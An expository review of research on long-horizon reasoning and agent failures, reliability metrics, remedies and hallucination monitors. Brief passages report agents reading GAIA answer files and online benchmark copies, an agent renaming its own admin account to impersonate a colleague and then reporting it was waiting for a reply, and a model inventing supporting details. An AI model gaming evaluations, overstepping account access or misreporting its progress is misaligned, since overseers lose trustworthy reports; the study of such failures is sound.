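The study left out specialised reasoning models such as o1 and DeepSeek-R1, and the five models it did test are now old. *Reasoning Models Lose their Way with Long Deduction*, by Alnegheimish, Ilieva and Kim, partly fills this gap. It tested eight reasoning models on logic problems that needed up to 22 successive inferences, and every model eventually did no better than chance.

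Early errors matter in ordinary reasoning too. *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* (2025) found that final accuracy was 40% lower on average when a model's first reasoning step pointed to a wrong answer. Question difficulty probably doesn't explain the whole gap. Harder questions cause more errors at both the start and the end, but accuracy was still 33% lower among the easiest questions.

### Right answers from wrong working

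In the experiments of Chapra and colleagues, 14.5% of the correct final answers came after at least one wrong intermediate step. The share varied a lot by task. For Claude, it was 8% on the variables task and 56% on the alliances task, where Gemini's share was 62%. The alliances percentages are based on very few correct answers, about 14 of 25 for Claude and 8 of 13 for Gemini.

The researchers describe these answers as lucky guesses. They checked 20 of the alliance cases by hand and found none in which the model had taken a different but valid route. Some of the variable cases can be explained without luck. If a model gets variable A wrong and a later step replaces A with a new value, the error disappears. The model's written steps may also differ from the computation that produced its answer.

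R-HORIZON similarly found that models got the last answer in a chain right far more often than they got all the answers right, although each problem was supposed to need the one before. It suggests that the models may have seen the original problems in training. Another possibility, suggested by the chain about Aya, is that the models guessed what was missing. The last problem in that chain lets ω be a 13th root of unity not equal to a missing number. Anyone familiar with such problems would guess that the number is 1, which is correct, and could then solve the problem without the earlier answers.

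*GeoLaux* (2025) looked for the same fault in geometry, scoring both the working and the answer. When the prompt gave the correct answer, models reasoned less carefully and often justified it with flawed working. When correct working was required, 18 models lost more than half of their accuracy between problems of one to four steps and problems of 13 to 24. A benchmark that checks only final answers will therefore overstate how well models reason, perhaps most on the hardest problems.

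### Agents that plan over many actions

An agent that plans also has to act, and its environment can change what the next step should be. In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) built the HORIZON benchmark to study how agents fail as such tasks get longer. They define a task's length as the fewest actions a perfect agent would need. For example, buying wireless headphones for under $200 has a length of eight, even if an agent takes more actions because it keeps clicking a broken button.

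Researchers lengthened tasks involving websites, operating systems, databases and a simulated robot by inserting necessary steps or joining several tasks, then collected more than 3,100 runs by GPT-5 and Claude 4 models. As tasks grew longer, success rates usually held steady or declined slowly at first, then dropped sharply. The drop came after very few extensions for website tasks but took more for operating system and database tasks, so there is no single number of steps at which agents start to fail much more often.

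The researchers sorted the failures into seven categories, and one run can belong to several:

| Failure | Example | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|
| Environment | The agent misses a "permission denied" error and carries on as if the command had worked | Short and long tasks |
| Instruction | Told to use the "mismatching" bowl, the robot uses the matching one | Short and long tasks |
| False assumption | The agent assumes that every database table records a creation date | Short and long tasks |
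| Planning error | The agent deletes a backup before it has finished moving the data | Short and long tasks |
| Catastrophic forgetting | The agent filters for new products, then later buys a renewed one | Mainly long tasks |
| History error accumulation | An early table wrongly includes deleted records, and all later analysis uses it | Mainly long tasks |
| Memory limitation | Earlier figures drop out of the context while the agent scrolls through a list | Mainly long tasks |

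Even the last three are only rare in short tasks, not impossible. Two of them are tied to length almost by definition, because an agent can't overflow its context or build on many earlier mistakes in a short task. Catastrophic forgetting is more informative. The instruction is still in the context, but the agent stops acting on it. (In machine learning, the term more often means that new training has erased an old skill.)

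Planning errors happen in tasks of any length, but in a long task more steps depend on them. Wang, Bai and colleagues conclude that planning and memory failures become the dominant failures as tasks get longer. Their evidence for this is limited, because they mainly break down failures by type of environment rather than by task length.

The labels are also uncertain. Two experts who independently labelled 40 failed runs had an agreement score of only 0.61. A judge model, which labelled the rest, scored 0.84 against one human annotator on 40 runs. The judge therefore closely matched one person's reading of the categories, but the right label is still unclear where experts disagree. Forty runs are also very few for seven categories, some of which may have appeared only once or twice.

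### From the first bad decision to the end of the run

Agents often make the decisive error well before the first visible sign of failure. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Failure as a Process*, studied 1,184 failed runs by coding agents, with two people checking every label. In half of the runs, the agent had made its decisive error by step 7. At around step 12, the median run passed the point after which it never recovered, and the first visible sign of failure came at around step 16. The researchers identified these points in hindsight and only in runs that failed, so a better agent might still have recovered after step 12.

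*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined successful runs as well as failed ones. Human annotators looked for the first mistake in each of 2,518 runs in software engineering, computer use and science. After a first mistake, agents still completed the task in 30.5% of cases, and in 38.5% they never noticed the mistake. Invalid actions were the most common errors, but most resulted from earlier errors. Failures more often began with errors of reasoning and planning. A judge model decided which errors were causes and which were consequences, and a second judge agreed with it only moderately, at 0.64.

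A step was also about 11 to 14 times as likely to be wrong after a wrong step as after a correct one. Some of this could come from differences in task difficulty rather than from one error causing the next. If half of all runs had an error rate of 2% and the other half, on harder tasks, had a rate of 60%, the ratio would be about three even if errors had no effect on each other. But differences in difficulty alone would have to be extreme to produce a ratio of 11.

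*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which no single step looks like a typical model error. An agent in a simulated software company had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find a code repository, then copy the code and start a server. The agent was logged in to the company chat as an administrator. It opened the user administration page and renamed its own account "Alex Turner" instead of searching for Alex in the directory. It then sent the question to a different colleague, in a message addressed to Alex.

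The agent then acted as if Alex had received the question, and for the remaining 81 turns it reported that it was waiting for a reply. Two of its results contained evidence of what had gone wrong, but it never used it. The run ended with no code copied, no server running and the account still under the wrong name. The first bad decision was a planning error, the belief that Alex had the message was a tracking error, and the long wait was a failure to recognise a dead branch.

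Wang, Wen and colleagues found the same pattern in 95 failed runs by teams of agents. The error that led to failure typically occurred about 18% of the way through the run. In 72% of the runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the failure became visible, but the agents rarely acted on it. When they did make a new plan, they usually changed the next action but kept the false belief, so the same problem came back in another form. Claude labelled all the runs, and the researchers report no score for its agreement with human annotators, so the exact percentages are somewhat uncertain.

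### Separating bad plans from lost information

Letting a program do the tracking can help distinguish planning failures from tracking failures. *The Deterministic Horizon* (Yiu, 2026) tested twelve models on tasks that required following a changing state. Without tools, accuracy fell below 50% somewhere between 19 and 31 steps. On one task, models that could use tools scored 76% to 94%, compared with 17% to 42% for written reasoning alone. If a model succeeds once a program stores and updates the state, its earlier failures probably came from tracking rather than planning. In the three-bank problem, a short program could track the balances without error, but the model would still have to choose the method.

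*LongHorizon-Harness* keeps a record of the task's state outside the model's own run and has a separate auditor check the environment after each round. With this harness, Claude Opus 4.7's success rate on a set of computer tasks rose from 20.0% to 34.3%. Qwen 3.7-Plus rose from 51.8% to 80.7% on another benchmark, but only from 2.8% to 8.3% on a harder one. The harness adds both the record and the auditor, so these results don't show how much of the gain comes from better tracking alone.

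## The two kinds of failure compared on the same measures

Misremembering Varnholt's birth date and choosing a bad savings plan are hard to compare by counting mistakes, because a bad plan may contain no false statement. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2026) also treats planning errors as separate from hallucination. But both failures can be compared on whether they happen again when the agent repeats the task, whether the agent's confidence predicts them, and which remedy makes them less common.

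### Measuring whether a failure recurs

Suppose an agent attempts every task several times, and *p* is the share of its attempts at a given task that succeed. Rabanser and colleagues define outcome consistency as the average over all tasks of

(2*p* − 1)²

A task the agent always passes or always fails scores 1, and a task it passes half the time scores 0. An agent with 80% accuracy scores 1 if it fails the same tasks in every run, but only 0.36 if it has an 80% chance of passing each task.

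Two other measures describe what a user gets from repeated attempts. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts at a task succeeds. Pass^k is the chance that all of them do, as systems-analysis.ru's *Τ bench* explains. If the attempts are independent,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

pass^k = *p*^*k*

For an agent with an 80% chance of success on every task, pass@5 is 1 − 0.2⁵, or 99.97%, and pass^5 is 0.8⁵, or 33%. For an agent that always passes 80% of the tasks and always fails the rest, both measures are 80%. Pass@5 matters to a programmer who can test five versions of a program and keep one that works, while pass^5 matters more to an airline whose agent answers five customers with the same request.

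Failures can be concentrated in particular tasks even when pass^k is low. According to *ReliabilityBench* (2026), agents that succeed 60% of the time on τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks, may be consistent over repeated runs only 25% of the time. The Working Prototype's *build for reliability* describes the requirement as eight successes out of eight. If every task had a 60% chance of success, agents would meet that requirement on only 1.7% of tasks. The 25% figure suggests that agents pass some tasks nearly every time and fail others nearly every time.

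With only five runs per task, chance inflates the outcome consistency score. An agent with a 50% chance of success on every task should score 0, but its five runs can't split evenly, and it will score 0.2 on average. If the runs are independent, a measured score of 0.74 corresponds to a true score of about 0.68.

Consistency needs to be read alongside accuracy because an agent that fails every time also scores high on consistency. Claude 3 Haiku, an old and weak model, succeeded on only 12.9% of the GAIA tasks, but its outcome consistency of 0.84 ties for the highest on Princeton's *Benchmark* page for GAIA. On τ-bench, its accuracy was 20.5% and its consistency was 0.76, according to Princeton's *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)*.

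### Fifteen models on GAIA and τ-bench

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton tested fifteen models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The models attempted 165 GAIA tasks and 26 τ-bench tasks, five times each. In the τ-bench tasks, the agent works for an airline and talks to a simulated customer who wants, for example, to move to an earlier flight. The agent has to update a database while following the airline's rules, and a run succeeds only if the database ends up in the correct state. The original set had 50 airline tasks, but other researchers had found errors in 24 of them, so Rabanser's team used the other 26.

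Where a model allowed it, the team set the temperature to zero, which makes the model always choose the most likely next word. The runs still differed because of small numerical effects in the computation. Agents that run at a higher temperature may be less consistent than these results suggest.

Overall reliability improved slightly, with a moderate gain on τ-bench and hardly any on GAIA. The overall score averages consistency, robustness and the quality of the agent's confidence ratings. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* reports that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable on GAIA than the models they replaced. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that τ-bench's fixed set of tools makes consistent behaviour easier, whereas GAIA's use of the open web creates more ways to fail. They add that differences in difficulty or test procedure could also be responsible.

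The tracker also corrects a mistake in the preprint. The original formula gave a task a score of zero whenever its runs disagreed at all, so older published figures for outcome consistency are too low. With the corrected formula, the fifteen agents average 0.74 on GAIA, and the tracker's combined scores imply about 0.72 on τ-bench. On average, then, failures are about equally repeatable on the two benchmarks, but a single model can differ a lot between them. The τ-bench column below comes from Princeton's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*:

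| GPT-5.2 | GAIA | τ-bench |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 33.2% | 60.3% |
| Outcome consistency | 0.58 | 0.80 |
| Calibration (1 is perfect) | 0.81 | 0.73 |
| Discrimination (0.5 is chance) | 0.80 | 0.57 |

GPT-5.2 was less accurate and less consistent on GAIA, but its confidence ratings were much better at separating its successes from its failures there.

GAIA's three difficulty levels show how the measures change as tasks need more steps and tools. Accuracy fell with difficulty for every model, and the gap between strong and weak models was widest at level 3. Consistency usually rose or fell steadily from level 1 to level 3, depending on the model, rather than being lowest at level 2. The formula (2*p* − 1)² gives this pattern if most models stay on one side of a 50% success rate, because consistency falls as *p* drops from 90% to 50% and rises as *p* drops from 50% to 10%.

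The cost of a run became less predictable on harder tasks for most models. Gemini and many Claude models also took far more actions on them. Calibration and discrimination got slightly worse on average, with large differences between models. Robustness showed no clear relationship with difficulty.

These results are only indirect evidence about recall and reasoning, because neither benchmark tests one separately from the other. GAIA mixes search with reasoning, and its harder tasks need more tools and more searching as well as more steps, so its difficulty levels don't isolate the effect of chain length. A τ-bench task combines conversation, database lookups, rules and a little arithmetic. Wrong charges or refunds were the most common violation of the airline's constraints.

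Some agents also found GAIA's answers. The Princeton team discovered that agents could read a file containing the answer to their task, and that they had often gone directly to online copies of the benchmark. The team has since removed the answers from the file and blocked common sites that host the benchmark.

### When confidence warns of a failure

When the agents rated their confidence from 0 to 100, they could see the full history of the run. Calibration improved in recent models on both benchmarks, but discrimination improved only on τ-bench.

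The improvement on τ-bench started from a very low level. Rabanser and colleagues tested whether accuracy rose when they kept only an agent's most confident runs. For most models, it was no higher than for runs chosen at random. Confidence modestly predicted success only for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7. Across all fifteen agents, the tracker's scores imply an average discrimination of about 0.55 on τ-bench, compared with 0.72 on GAIA. Individual τ-bench scores are very noisy, with only 26 tasks, but the average suggests that confidence is a poor warning of failure on that benchmark.

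A possible explanation is that failed searches are easier to notice. An agent that never found the page it needed has a reason to doubt its answer. An airline agent that misapplies a refund rule gets no error message, because the database accepts the wrong amount. The experiment doesn't test this explanation, and the difference may also come from the wording of the confidence prompts. The GAIA prompt includes questions about whether the agent found reliable information and checked several sources, which may help it notice missing information.

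More accurate agents don't necessarily give better warning of their failures. On GAIA, the four most accurate agents have better calibration than the other eleven, averaging 0.83 against 0.66, but worse discrimination, averaging 0.68 against 0.74. The most accurate agent, which succeeds 79.2% of the time, has the lowest discrimination of all, at 0.57. Perhaps most of the failures that remain in a strong agent look like successes.

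Models decline to answer at very different rates on AA-Omniscience, which tests pure recall, so how much warning a user gets depends heavily on the model. The τ-bench result for long chains is discouraging, but the benchmark mixes too many things to establish how much warning users get there.

### More thinking

The fairest way to compare remedies is to keep the model the same and change one thing. In *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025) gave models the same questions with thinking off, or at its minimum, and with a small amount of thinking. They used 800 questions from SimpleQA and all 824 from FRAMES, without search. FRAMES questions combine several facts, such as "What Pink Floyd album came out the year Pablo Picasso died?" The table gives percentages of all questions, before and after the increase in thinking.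 On the remaining questions, the model declined to answer.

| Model | SimpleQA, right | SimpleQA, wrong | FRAMES, right | FRAMES, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20 → 41 | 25 → 15 | 15 → 65 | 10 → 15 |
| GPT-5 mini | 15 → 22 | 82 → 41 | 22 → 47 | 62 → 31 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 13 → 22 | 29 → 48 | 17 → 33 | 25 → 26 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 23 → 26 | 38 → 46 | 50 → 53 | 42 → 37 |
| Qwen3-8B | 4 → 3 | 77 → 30 | 8 → 17 | 64 → 37 |
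| Qwen3-14B | 4 → 3 | 49 → 33 | 9 → 18 | 37 → 34 |

Five of the six models gained more on FRAMES, where they had to connect facts as well as recall them, than on SimpleQA. The two Qwen models gained nothing on SimpleQA but about doubled their scores on FRAMES. Some of GPT-5's large gain on FRAMES came from answering more often, since it had abstained on 75% of the questions when it used minimal thinking. But when it did answer, it was also right 81% of the time instead of 58%.

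Thinking also helps with single facts, especially obscure ones. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) found that thinking improved Gemini 3 Pro's recall by 20.1 points for rare facts and 11.3 points for popular ones. Leading models could recall 10% to 20% of facts only with thinking.

*Thinking to Recall* looked for the reason by changing what Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote before it answered. Without thinking, the model got 20.6% of the SimpleQA Verified questions right. With its own reasoning, it got 27.9%. Replacing that reasoning with the sentence "Let me think." repeated to the same length still gave 26.2%. The extra text seems to let the model do more computation, whatever the text contains. But accuracy over repeated attempts improved only up to about 2,000 tokens of filler and then declined.

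The content of the reasoning also mattered. When asked for the tenth king of Nepal, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave the wrong name without reasoning first. It answered correctly when the researchers gave it the list of earlier kings from its own reasoning, without the answer, but filler of the same length didn't help.

This kind of recall is partly a chain of reasoning, in which an early error can lead to later ones. On SimpleQA Verified, 41.4% of answers were right when all the facts in the reasoning were correct, compared with 26.4% when at least one was false. Hard questions may cause both false facts in the reasoning and wrong answers, but a gap remained when the researchers compared different runs of the same question.

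Turning thinking on and making it longer have different effects. When Zhao and colleagues increased the amount of thinking in 14 models, most didn't become consistently more accurate. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote more than eight times as much reasoning with almost no change in accuracy. Google's Gemini 2.5 models gained over six points on SimpleQA, but mainly because the smallest thinking budget had cut their reasoning short.

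Longer thinking often produced more wrong answers. On SimpleQA, the share of all questions that a model answered wrongly rose by 9 percentage points for GPT-5, 12 for o3-mini, more than 15 for GPT-5 mini and 25 for gpt-oss-20b. Zhao and colleagues call this share the hallucination ratio, but it isn't comparable with AA-Omniscience's hallucination rate. For gpt-oss-20b, 95% of the new wrong answers were to questions it had previously abstained on. Two models, Grok-3 mini and a small DeepSeek model, gave fewer wrong answers with longer thinking, mostly because they abstained more.

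In one example, gpt-oss-20b first guessed that a researcher had received an honour "maybe in 2005". It then made up supporting details and concluded that it was "fairly sure" of the date, which was wrong. Zhao and colleagues call this confirmation bias. They report that wrong answers first appeared 17% of the way through long reasoning, compared with 46% in short reasoning. That comparison is weaker than it looks, because the same position is a smaller percentage of a longer text.

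They also give a theoretical reason for the limit. If a model stores *I* units of information about an answer that is equally likely to be any of *m* options, then however long it thinks,

error rate ≥ 1 − (*I* + ln 2) / ln *m*

For a birthday that the model never learned, *I* is 0 and *m* is 365, so the error rate must be at least 88%. The bound is loose, since a random date is wrong 99.7% of the time. The theorem doesn't determine how much a real model has stored, so thinking could still help a model recall some facts it seemed to have forgotten, but the theorem does explain why those gains run out.

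The savings problem has no such limit, because the table of interest rates is in the prompt and determines the answer. More thinking can therefore help until the model runs out of space or starts making new errors. The large gains on the running-sum task, where thinking also stopped Qwen3 models from being misled by their earlier mistakes, fit this account. Models may already use thinking well in mathematics. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) added "think step-by-step" to prompts for four reasoning models. Their recall improved slightly (gpt-oss-20b gained 1.1 and 1.3 points on two question sets), but they did no better on a mathematics benchmark. The paper attributes this to training, which had already taught the models to reason well about mathematics but not about recall.

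### Access to search

More thinking can't replace searching for information a model lacks. Zhao and colleagues tested GPT-5 mini on 200 questions from BrowseComp-Plus, a version of BrowseComp with a fixed collection of documents. With a search tool, more thinking raised accuracy from 41.2% to 53.0% and cut wrong answers from 16.6% to 8.0% of all questions. Without the tool, nearly twenty times as much reasoning left accuracy unchanged and raised the share of wrong answers by more than ten percentage points.

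Search also helps when a chain of reasoning lacks a fact. In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026) had groups of mostly small open-weight models debate questions that required several facts. Access to retrieved documents cut the failure rate from 74.6% to 36.4%. The documents supplied facts that the models may not have known, so this result doesn't show that search improves reasoning.

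In the running sum, by contrast, the prompt already contains every number, so search can't help. It could even cause errors, since irrelevant text between the steps led to miscounts in Serval's experiment. A program that stores the state and does the arithmetic is more useful, and greatly improved accuracy in Yiu's tests. Scores on expert exams taken with tools combine the effects of search and of such programs.

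### Voting over repeated runs

Voting works when the right answer is the most common one, even if individual runs often fail. In factual recall, the most common answer is often wrong. Zhao and colleagues took the majority answer from up to 15 runs of each question. On SimpleQA, the accuracy of o3-mini didn't change, GPT-5 mini gained about one point, and Gemini 2.5 Flash gained four.

But voting reduced wrong answers for all five models tested. With 15 runs instead of one, the share of questions answered wrongly fell by about 5 percentage points for o3-mini, 8 for GPT-5 mini and more than 15 for the small DeepSeek model. When voting removed a wrong answer from GPT-5 mini on SimpleQA, the result was an abstention 74% of the time and a correct answer 26% of the time. For Qwen3-8B, 97% were abstentions. This is probably because guesses vary from run to run. If a model gives ten different birthdays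 in ten runs and "I don't know" in the other five, "I don't know" gets the most votes.

Pass@k makes recall look better, because it counts a question as answered even if the right answer appears in only one run out of a hundred. *Thinking to Recall* found that the share of questions answered correctly at least once kept growing with more attempts, and that thinking nearly doubled that share for Qwen3-32B in some cases. A vote can't pick out an answer that appears so rarely, so the user would need another way to recognise it, such as looking it up.

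Voting helps more with chains of reasoning than with factual questions if the errors in the chains are independent slips. At 99% accuracy per step, 74% of runs of the thirty-year savings problem end with the right balance. If five runs vote, the right balance wins an outright majority at least 89% of the time, and it can also win without a majority because the wrong balances will usually differ. But with 300 steps, only about 5% of runs are right, and 78% of the time none of the five will be. Voting on whole answers then fails, though voting at every step can still work, as it did in the million-move Tower of Hanoi. Neither kind of voting helps with a step that the model usually gets wrong in the same way.

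The result changes again when the runs can see one another's answers. In the debates that Pitre and colleagues studied, going from three agents to seven didn't significantly reduce failures. Reasoning errors became less common, but the larger groups more often suppressed a correct minority answer. This evidence applies to discussion, not to plain voting, where no run can influence another.

### The task types side by side

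Asterisks mark cells that rest on thin evidence, such as a single model, a mixed benchmark or an inference from how the task works.

| Task | Typical first error | How it spreads | Repeatability | Confidence signal | Effective remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual recall | A false memory or a guess | Mostly stays in one answer, though false facts in the reasoning can mislead it | Guesses often vary, but the right answer may rarely appear | Depends on the model; longer thinking can make it falsely confident* | Search; a modest amount of thinking; voting, mainly by increasing abstention |
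| Search-then-synthesise | A poor query, an early stop or a mishandled candidate | Into later searches and the written answer | Partly repeatable on GAIA* | Useful but imperfect on GAIA* | More thinking combined with search* |
| Chain with steps supplied | A slip in one step | Into every later step that uses the result | Most slips vary, but a few hard steps fail repeatedly | Probably weak, because a wrong total looks like a right one* | Thinking; a program that tracks the state; voting at each step |
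| Chain the model plans | A bad plan or a false belief about the state | Through the rest of the run, unless the agent revises it | Partly repeatable on τ-bench* | Close to chance on τ-bench* | Thinking*; external tracking of the state; search if a fact is missing* |

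## Monitoring answers that rest on facts and sources

Search, extra thinking and voting make errors less common, but some still reach the final answer. A monitor is a program or person that checks an agent's work before anyone relies on it. An answer from memory comes with no documents, so the monitor has to look for signs that the model is guessing. When the agent has searched, the monitor can compare each statement in the answer with the pages in the trajectory.

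### Asking again and comparing the answers

A model that is guessing often gives a different answer each time, as DeepSeek-V3 did with Adam Kalai's birthday. Semantic entropy turns this into a score. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, had models answer each question ten times, with some randomness, and grouped the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one. If *p*_j is the share of answers in group *j*, then

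semantic entropy = −Σ *p*_j log₂ *p*_j

Suppose a model is asked ten times when Varnholt was born, and it answers 1872 five times, 1871 three times and 1869 twice. The entropy of these answers is about 1.49 bits; it would be zero if all ten agreed. The monitor flags any question whose answers have an entropy above a chosen cut-off.

Averaged over 30 combinations of model and question set, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.79 for detecting wrong answers, compared with 0.69 for entropy based on the exact wording. The models tested, such as LLaMA 2, are now old. The method can also group answers incorrectly. When asked about the launch of BSkyB's digital service, one model generated "in 1998" in one answer and "on 1 October 1998" in others, and the method counted this as disagreement.

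Several later methods keep the basic idea. *When Answers Stray from Questions* (2026) mentions SINdex, which groups answers with a similarity measure that takes less compute, and notes that all such methods still need several runs per question. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) describes semantic entropy probes, which avoid the extra runs by predicting the entropy from the model's internal state.

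Semantic entropy scored lower in recent tests, though these used different questions and models. In *BEACON* (2026), it scored 0.60 on its own, while a detector that combined it with 30 other signals scored 0.82. In *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection*, Li, Dai and Li (2026) measured scores of 0.66 to 0.78 on three small models, then trained the models to vary their answers more. This training raised the score for Llama 3 8B on one question set from 0.68 to 0.75. Ordinary training on the same kind of data raised it almost as much, so the added variety may not explain the gain.

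### When the model repeats its mistake

Sampling detects differences between a model's answers, but a model can give the same wrong answer every time. If it has wrongly learned that Varnholt was born in 1872, it may say so in all ten samples. The entropy is then zero, as it would be if all ten answers were right. Li and colleagues found that Llama 3 8B gave ten identical answers for about 12% of its hallucinations on one question set. A monitor that relied on sampling could catch these only by flagging every question with ten identical answers, including those the model got right.

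Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, called an error self-consistent if 15 sampled answers all matched the model's default answer in meaning, and separated these errors from ones that varied. Semantic entropy scored 0.82 to 0.92 on errors that varied and 0.36 to 0.54 on self-consistent ones, which is about chance or worse. The low scores follow almost entirely from the definition, because a self-consistent error has the lowest possible entropy, so it can tie with a right answer but can hardly ever score as more suspicious.

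More worryingly, they found that larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples, but about as many self-consistent errors as smaller models, or slightly more. If this continues in newer models, sampling will miss a growing share of errors.

Checking answers with a different model helps, because different models tend to repeat different mistakes. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. On one set of self-consistent errors by a smaller Qwen model, a detector that used that model's internal state scored 0.83. One that used Llama 3.1 70B's internal state as it processed the same answers scored 0.87, and combining the two added less than 0.01.

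Sampling also becomes less sensitive within long answers. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) found that, in runs of false claims, the later claims had 28% to 34% lower semantic entropy than the first and were nearly four times as numerous. Once a model has written that Varnholt studied in Leipzig, it may name the same invented teacher in every sample. The comparison covers only false claims, so it doesn't show how much harder they become to tell from true ones.

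### Reading the model's internal state

A probe is a small classifier that takes as input a model's activations, the numbers the model computes as it processes text. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the sum to a probability that the current word is part of a false statement. The probe needs no extra runs of the model and can flag a name or date as the model writes it.

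In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained probes on about 25,000 answers in which Claude 4 Sonnet had used web search to mark which names, dates and citations had support. The table gives AUROC for Llama 3.3 70B, with the share of false items caught at a 10% false-alarm rate in brackets. The last column is for probes trained together with small additions to the model.

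| Test | Semantic entropy | Linear probe | Probe with additions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long factual answers | 0.71 (39%) | 0.87 (65%) | 0.90 (72%) |
| Long medical answers | 0.60 (26%) | 0.87 (65%) | 0.91 (71%) |
| Short trivia answers | 0.81 (55%) | 0.95 (86%) | 0.98 (95%) |

The labels contain errors too. In a test with planted errors, Claude found 81% of them and wrongly marked 16% of the unchanged items.

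Obeso and colleagues also used a probe to stop Llama mid-answer on SimpleQA and replace the answer with an abstention. Without the probe, the model attempted about 80% of the questions and got fewer than 30% of those right. The probe raised that share, but reducing wrong answers meaningfully also removed about half of the right ones. The researchers consider this loss too large for practical use. Their probes detect invented items, so they can miss a false link between real ones, such as a claim that Varnholt studied with a real teacher who never met her.

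Newer results disagree about how good probes are. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) reports probe scores of 0.90 to 0.93 on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, and found that probes beat the sampling methods. But *Detection Without Correction* (2026) found that simple measures of output confidence beat probes in every model above 410 million parameters. Its main test used short trivia questions, where a model's word probabilities are already informative. The results of Obeso and colleagues partly agree. On short trivia answers from Llama 3.1 8B, a measure based on word probabilities scored 0.94 and the linear probe scored 0.92. An advantage of probes is that a monitor can read them before the model has written anything.

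*Detection Without Correction* also tried to correct hallucinations by pushing the activations in the direction that the probe associated with truth, but this failed in all seven models.

Probes may also detect recall rather than truth. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, argue that activations mainly show whether the model is recalling something about the subject. A model may complete "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago" because the two names often appear together in its training text. Its activations then look much like those for correct recall. The researchers identified such errors by blocking the model's access to the subject's name and measuring how much its prediction changed. On Llama 3 8B, detectors scored only 0.48 to 0.69 on errors that depended heavily on the name, and 0.86 to 0.93 on the rest.

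The hard cases made up about 16% of that model's errors overall, but about 29% of its errors on the most popular subjects. A probe is therefore more likely to catch an invented birthday for Varnholt than a plausible mistake about someone famous.

Probing a model directly requires access to its activations, which most users of commercial models don't have. They could instead pass the finished answer through an open-weight model and probe that model. Obeso and colleagues found that this usually lowered AUROC by only 0.02 to 0.04, although probes did worse on text from larger models.

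### Stated confidence with a cut-off

The easiest way to monitor answers is to ask the agent how confident it is and send every answer below a cut-off to a person. This works only if confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, which it often does poorly. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), the stated confidence of four models had an AUROC of 0.53 to 0.60. Stated confidence was more useful on GAIA, where agents could see how their searches had gone.

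The same probability cut-off can also give very different error rates for different models. *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions* (2026) evaluated models that give a probability for each option. Among answers with a probability of at least 90%, the error rate was 1.7% for the best model and 12.8% for the worst. The best model reached that level on 69% of its answers, so a person would still have to check the other 31%.

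Too little confidence is also a problem. In *Decision and System One models in rheumatology* (2026), a 90% confidence cut-off sent 82 of GPT-6 Luna's answers for review, and only seven of them were wrong. In Sánchez's chart-reading test (*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, 2026), Claude Fable 5 got 97% of the questions right with an average stated confidence of 89, while Gemini 3.1 Pro got 84% right with an average of 98. A shared cut-off would probably let a larger share of the less accurate model's answers through without review.

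The cut-off should therefore come from a sample of the model's own answers to similar questions, with the errors already marked. Even then, the choice of cut-off may be limited, because models tend to repeat the same few confidence values. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) counted only 15 to 22 usable cut-offs on mathematics problems. On programming problems, one model gave half of its answers its highest confidence value, so no cut-off could separate the better answers in that half.

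### Checking a report claim by claim

Like DeepHalluBench, a claim-level monitor first splits the agent's report into separate claims. It has to keep any dates, units and conditions, because "Varnholt wrote six works" is easier to support than "Varnholt wrote six works performed in London before 1900". The monitor can skip sentences that need no evidence, such as "The next part covers her later life."

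The next step is to match each claim to its cited passage. Hirsch and colleagues first use the trajectory to discard citations to pages the agent never retrieved, since some agents invent web addresses. The researchers take each page's text from the trajectory instead of downloading it again, because the page may have changed or gone behind a paywall. A judge model then decides whether the passage supports the claim. The instructions in *CompareDR* (2026) allow a verdict of partial support, for example if a page confirms Varnholt's birth year but not her birthplace. Under the same instructions, failing to obtain a page doesn't count as contradicting the claim.

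If the cited passage doesn't support the claim, or the claim has no citation, the monitor searches the other retrieved documents. If they support the claim, it needs only a new citation. Otherwise, it needs new evidence or must be removed. *CompareDR* judges separately whether the original citation supports the claim and whether the claim is true, and forbids using extra sources to justify a bad citation.

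Finally, the monitor flags what is left and attaches the closest passage it found. Sánchez calls a record that traces a claim to a specific source a "receipt", and argues that someone signing off on a report can check a receipt but not a confidence score.

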